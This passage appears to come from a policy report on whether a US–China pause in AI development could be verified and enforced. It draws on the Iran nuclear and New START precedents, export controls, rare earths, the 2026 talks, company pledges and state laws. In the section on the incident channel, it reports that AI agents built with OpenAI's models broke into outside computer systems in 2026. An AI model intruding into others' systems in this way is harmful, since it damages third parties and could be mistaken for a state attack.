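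The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Heavy fighting died down in April, but no nuclear talks followed, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

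By mid-November inspectors still couldn't say what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA estimates could supply up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station since June 2025, but before then they inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that they also don't know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan.

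Iran says it will keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war is definitively over and its conditions are met. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suspects that the inspections would serve to measure how well American weapons worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). He has an obvious motive for claiming this, but a survey of the damage would help anyone planning another attack. Both rounds of bombing also followed critical IAEA findings, so Iran has reason to see inspection as dangerous even if the inspectors are neutral.

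Verification worked until the parties dismantled it. Enforcement failed against both sides, since no one could make the United States keep its commitments and sanctions didn't bring Iran back into compliance. Which side gained leverage depends on the date. Iran had more in early 2025 than in 2018, because it was perhaps weeks from having material for a bomb. The strikes then wrecked its known plants, and on 28 October 2026 the IAEA's director said his agency had seen no attempt to repair them.

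The United States can now hurt Iran more than it could in 2018, but it knows much less about the uranium it most wants to control. It also seems in no hurry to make a deal. On 12 November Trump suggested that he didn't need one, and the next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said economic pain had made further military action unnecessary. The missing uranium is one of the few things Iran has left to bargain with, and if it expects the economic pain to continue whatever it does, it has little reason to admit inspectors.

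### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't admit American inspectors during the confrontation over Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Russia also stopped sending the data the treaty required, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

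Both governments said they still observed the numerical limits. Washington accused Russia of violating the inspection terms but never of exceeding the limits, as WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports. Satellites and spies could partly replace the inspectors.

Critics thought the United States had wasted its leverage two years before the suspension, when President Biden agreed to extend the treaty by five years without conditions. In a 2021 essay for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman quotes Senator Mitch McConnell's complaint that Biden "gave it up for free". Some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on serious talks about weapons the treaty didn't cover.

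Threatening not to extend the treaty would have given the United States leverage only if Russia valued the treaty more than the United States did. It is unclear whether Russia did, and carrying out the threat would have ended the treaty's limits in 2021.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and couldn't be extended again. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea but never formally accepted. He said he wanted an agreement that included China, which refuses to take part. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

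Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and the treaty's limits ended nearly six years later. Neither the United States nor Russia clearly gained leverage over the other, because both have reserve warheads they could load onto existing missiles. The United States gained more freedom to respond to China's growing arsenal, but Russia can now expand its forces too, and neither has to let the other inspect them.

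## Who holds the leverage in a pause between the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, and neither government is asking for a pause. But they have begun talking about AI risks, and each restricts exports that the other needs. Those restrictions are the most obvious things to negotiate over, because each government could relax or tighten its own without waiting for new technology.

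### What each side could use against a cheat

If China broke a pause, American developers could restart with a lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the United States is ahead, but narrowly enough for China to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

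The American advantage in chips looks larger. By Epoch AI's count, China has only about 5.5 per cent of the world's AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American allies also control essential stages of chip production. For example, the machines that print the finest circuits are Dutch.

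On 16 November the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At half speed, 750 H100s would exceed Scher and colleagues' proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would need about 85 years to reach 10²⁷. The rule combines computing power only across linked data centres, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips at several unconnected sites.

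China's quickest means of retaliation is to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply, and it has already used this position to make the United States suspend an export control. In October 2025, Beijing announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, later that month, and China agreed to suspend the new controls. In return, Washington suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

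China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has the world's largest manufacturing sector. Both would help it build data centres quickly if a pause collapsed, provided it had the chips, but it can't use either to punish a violation directly.

The table sets out what each side could do. The entries on speed and durability are judgments.

| Capability | What it could do after a violation | How soon it would matter | How well it lasts |
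|---|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | Let developers restart from ahead | Weeks or months | Shrinks as China learns from American work |
| American export controls | Cut off new chips and rented computing power | Months, because China keeps the chips it has | Weakens as Chinese chips improve |
| Allied chip-making | Deny China advanced machines, memory and manufacturing | Years for machines, months for memory | Depends on allied governments |
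| Chinese rare earths | Disrupt American manufacturing and arms production | Weeks or months | Weakens as other countries build refineries |
| Chinese electricity and manufacturing | Speed up construction in a renewed race | Months or years | Likely to last |
| China's own chip industry | Keep supplying Chinese developers during an American cutoff | Already matters | Grows with investment |

American export controls slow Chinese AI development directly, whereas a rare-earth cutoff would mostly hurt other American industries. But Washington will hesitate to tighten chip controls if it expects China to respond with a cutoff that leaves car factories and missile plants short of magnets. China can thus use rare earths to reduce *w*, the chance that the United States is willing to respond to cheating, in the earlier deterrence condition *s × w × L > G*. American rare-earth stockpiles and refineries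 would therefore make chip controls more credible.

### Why the side that is behind gains more from a freeze

The leader gives up more by joining a pause than the follower does, because the leader would probably win the race. Suppose the winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets nothing, unless a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent with a race and 10 per cent with a pause, as in Gan's game. If a pause leads to an even split, each country can expect 4.5 from it (0.9 × 5).

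| American chance of winning a race | American value of racing | Chinese value of racing | American gain from a pause | Chinese gain from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 3.9 |

If the United States thinks its chance of winning the race is above 75 per cent, it prefers racing to a pause that splits the benefits evenly, even though racing is much more dangerous. It would still accept a pause that gave it a larger share. If it puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, it needs at least 53 per cent of the benefits, and China would be better off accepting any share above 13 per cent than racing. The terms can therefore preserve part of the American lead and still benefit China.

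China might refuse such terms anyway, because a freeze that formally ranks it second could cause the kind of resentment that Japanese officers felt over the Washington Naval Treaty. Beijing might more easily accept a temporary freeze with a review date, though Washington would then have to consider how much of its lead would remain at the review. During a pause that covers only training, Chinese developers could keep studying published American research, and Chinese factories could keep improving their chips.

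The leader also has more reason to insist on proof of compliance. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, and the two countries agree to divide the gains 65 to 35. A pause that both sides keep is worth 5.85 to the United States and 3.15 to China. If a country gets nothing when the other cheats successfully, the United States does better by pausing than by racing only if the chance of successful Chinese cheating is below 18 per cent, while China could tolerate a 62 per cent chance of successful American cheating. American negotiators who demand more inspection than their Chinese counterparts may therefore want the agreement just as much. They may still be reluctant to offer the same access in return, because American laboratories have more secrets worth stealing.

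These calculations depend on what each government believes about the lead, and both may be too optimistic. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, while China thinks its own chance is 40 per cent. The United States then wants at least 60 per cent of the gains and China wants at least 27 per cent. A deal is still possible because both expect a race to be so dangerous. But if both put the danger of a race at only 20 per cent, their minimum shares rise to 80 and 36 per cent, and no division can satisfy them.

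Agreement about the danger could therefore be more useful than agreement about who is ahead. In this example, the two countries can disagree just as much about who is ahead and still reach a deal if both think the risk of catastrophe from a race is above about 31 per cent. This is one reason to begin with joint work on testing advanced models, even though that work doesn't itself limit AI development.

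Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the same belief gives him less reason to make concessions once talks begin.

### What Washington would lose by trading export controls for a promise

If China promised to stop training more capable systems, it would probably ask the United States to sell it more chips in return. If China broke its promise, Washington could formally reinstate its export controls very quickly. For example, the Commerce Department released its November rule on the 16th, scheduled it to take effect on the 19th, and invited comments afterwards.

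Applying a rule takes longer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition for existing arrangements, which runs until mid-February 2027. Suppliers also have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. Political hesitation can cause even longer delays. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce President Biden's broader rule on AI exports, and took another 18 months to issue a replacement. A pause agreement should therefore name the controls that would return, with their text already drafted, or include a snapback clause.

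Restoring export controls stops only new chip sales. Suppose the United States lets Chinese companies buy 100,000 advanced chips a month. China has about 1.1 million now, so it would have about 1.7 million after six months and 2.3 million after a year, before counting its own production. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, Chinese research would be 24 per cent faster after six months and 45 per cent faster after a year. The United States could end the sales in three days, but China would keep the chips it had already bought and the faster research they allow.

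American officials have no practical way to recall chips from China. Remote shut-off devices would help, but Chinese officials are already suspicious of them. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips could be tracked or disabled from abroad, and the company said it could not.

Washington has more control over chips in other countries. Under the November rule, an operator that already owns American chips needs new authorisation if it starts using them to provide restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. Washington can therefore still enforce limits on how these chips are used after they are sold, as long as the host country cooperates and someone checks the operator's customers.

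Instead of selling chips to China, Washington could license Chinese companies to rent computing power in third countries and withdraw the licences if China broke the pause. This would be safer, since China could use the chips without keeping them. China would value it less than owning chips, because its companies would depend on American permission and have to run their work on foreign machines. Selling chipmaking equipment would be the riskiest concession of this kind, since China could go on producing chips with it for years.

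The controls are also useful for verification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading limits on shipments. To comply, suppliers have to keep records of who uses their chips, and inspectors of a pause would need the same records. If Washington relaxes the limits, it should still require suppliers to keep these records. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule has already removed export restrictions on model weights, which a pause might need.

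Waiting also hurts the United States, because the controls will lose value as China's own industry improves. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 paper by Dodge and Hochberg for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites estimates that this kind of advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. That figure needs checking, because it appears in a section that they say an AI system largely wrote. With a half-life of five years, about two thirds of the advantage would remain after three years.

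Loosening the chip controls may already be worth less to Beijing. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. If so, a promise to sell more H200s would win very little restraint from Beijing. Access to newer chips would be worth more but more dangerous to give.

American leverage also depends on whether China believes the controls would ever end. On 1 December, according to HK01, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry described the new American rules as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI development. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay whatever they do, an offer to lift them will persuade China as little as offers of sanctions relief persuaded Iraq in the 1990s.

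### Whether a verified deal is reachable

The AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical team think governments could verify a deal well enough to make it worth signing. Dodge and Hochberg think a deal would be a serious mistake. They argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply with an AI agreement, but the Chinese Communist Party would block enforcement in China. They also expect China to support limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They recommend that the United States deny China advanced technology and move as fast as it can.

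The point about China's incentives is sound, and Scott Alexander and other supporters of a deal largely agree with it. But the country that is behind can benefit from an agreement without intending to cheat, and the country that is ahead can ask to be compensated for its lead.

The argument about cheating is stronger, because a government that controls its courts and press can more easily hide a violation. But that risk calls for inspections and for keeping the means to punish violations, neither of which depends on Chinese courts. The historical record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle its Krasnoyarsk radar, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal before Iran exceeded its limits.

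They are less consistent about whether governments can count compute. They say computing power isn't suitable for inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls that extend to chips already in other countries. Those controls also need ceilings and records. A government that can find out whether a Malaysian data centre is renting 750 chips to a Chinese company has some of the skills it would need to verify a pause, though it would also need access inside China.

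The deeper disagreement is over how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. If the United States can win such a race safely, it has little reason to give up its lead. If the race would probably end in catastrophe for both countries, denying chips to China gains time but doesn't make American AI systems safer.

Chinese officials haven't asked for a pause either. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. In a July speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and encouraged countries to use open-source AI. Openly released models would help countries that are behind, but would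 also make a pause harder to enforce because anyone can copy them.

Some commentary in China is more specific. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, writes in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk. It also calls for rules on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who teaches in Shenzhen, argues in a November essay for Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

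In a 2024 statement from a meeting in Beijing, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese and Western researchers proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule would restrict some of the research most likely to produce a breakout. But the Chinese signatories can't commit their government, and Beijing hasn't offered the inspections needed to verify compliance.

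### What the talks of 2026 have produced

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under the current arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement of the dialogue. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

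Xi then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one said "by November" and used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general.

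An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The September statements didn't define an incident.

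On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next exchange to cover pre-release tests of advanced models, human control and a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Neither government has explained what counts as human involvement or how anyone would check it. At the wider summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

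The two sides confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue, according to United Daily News. Public reporting does not make clear whether the meeting took place or what came of it. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as Sky News Arabia reports. Washington says China has not kept its promise to make rare earths easier for American companies to buy.

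Neither side has given up any enforcement capacity in these talks, so they are safe to continue but provide little evidence that either side would accept a burdensome limit. They could still be the kind of minor bargain that Schelling recommended for practice. Prompt and accurate incident reports would give each government some reason to believe the other's later declarations about chips.

When AI talks are held within trade negotiations, each side can offer chips, tariff cuts or rare earths in return for restraint on AI, which gives it more ways to make a deal worthwhile. But a dispute over soya beans could also interrupt the incident channel. The governments would do better to negotiate AI limits together with trade but agree to keep the channel open through any trade dispute. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, and neither government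 has published anything that contradicts him.

### What the companies have promised

Private companies do most of the development that a pause would stop, and some have made their own promises. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

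The new condition follows from the same incentives that governments face. A company that stops alone loses ground and gets nothing from its rivals in return. But if every developer adopts that condition, nobody has to pause when several are close together, which is when each is most tempted to cut corners. A promise to pause if named rivals verifiably did the same would be more useful, since it could take effect in a close race without leaving one company behind.

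In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow progress. His proposals included outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admit evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

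Embedded evaluators could notice a dangerous training run much earlier than outsiders. They would add little enforcement capacity unless they could stop the run or report it to someone who could. Before relying on them, a government should ask who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they may speak to regulators without its permission. The two pledges apply only to the companies that made them, and neither is a promise to pause.

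On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it might lose the president's favour, which could matter a good deal to firms that need export licences and government contracts. But he could overlook a breach by a company he liked, and his successor might ignore the accord. China therefore has no reason to treat it as an American commitment.

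### Which laws could bind the companies

Some existing laws could make a company keep a safety promise for a while. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework contained a pledge to pause, the state could penalise the developer for breaking it, unless the developer had first changed the framework and published its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

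A $1 million penalty is also tiny compared with what a leading model can earn, so *L* in the earlier inequality has a legal basis but remains very small. The European Union has stronger powers, because the European Commission can fine developers a share of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. But the EU can't stop a company from training a model in Texas and selling it outside the EU.

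American consumer-protection law might apply if a company misled customers about its safety practices, but it is poorly suited to stopping development because regulators would usually act after the company had trained the system. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face problems under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. They would probably want the government's permission first.

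A pause between the two governments would need new American law, probably including the power to stop a training run before it finishes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not done so. A California state senator told 玉渊谭天 that his state could move first while Washington was slow. California can regulate companies on its territory but can't make a treaty with China.

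Beijing can already require its companies to register public AI services and submit them for security review before release, and has many informal ways to make them obey. This reverses part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument. American courts would reliably enforce a pause only after Congress passed a law requiring one, so China could reasonably ask for that law before stopping its own companies.
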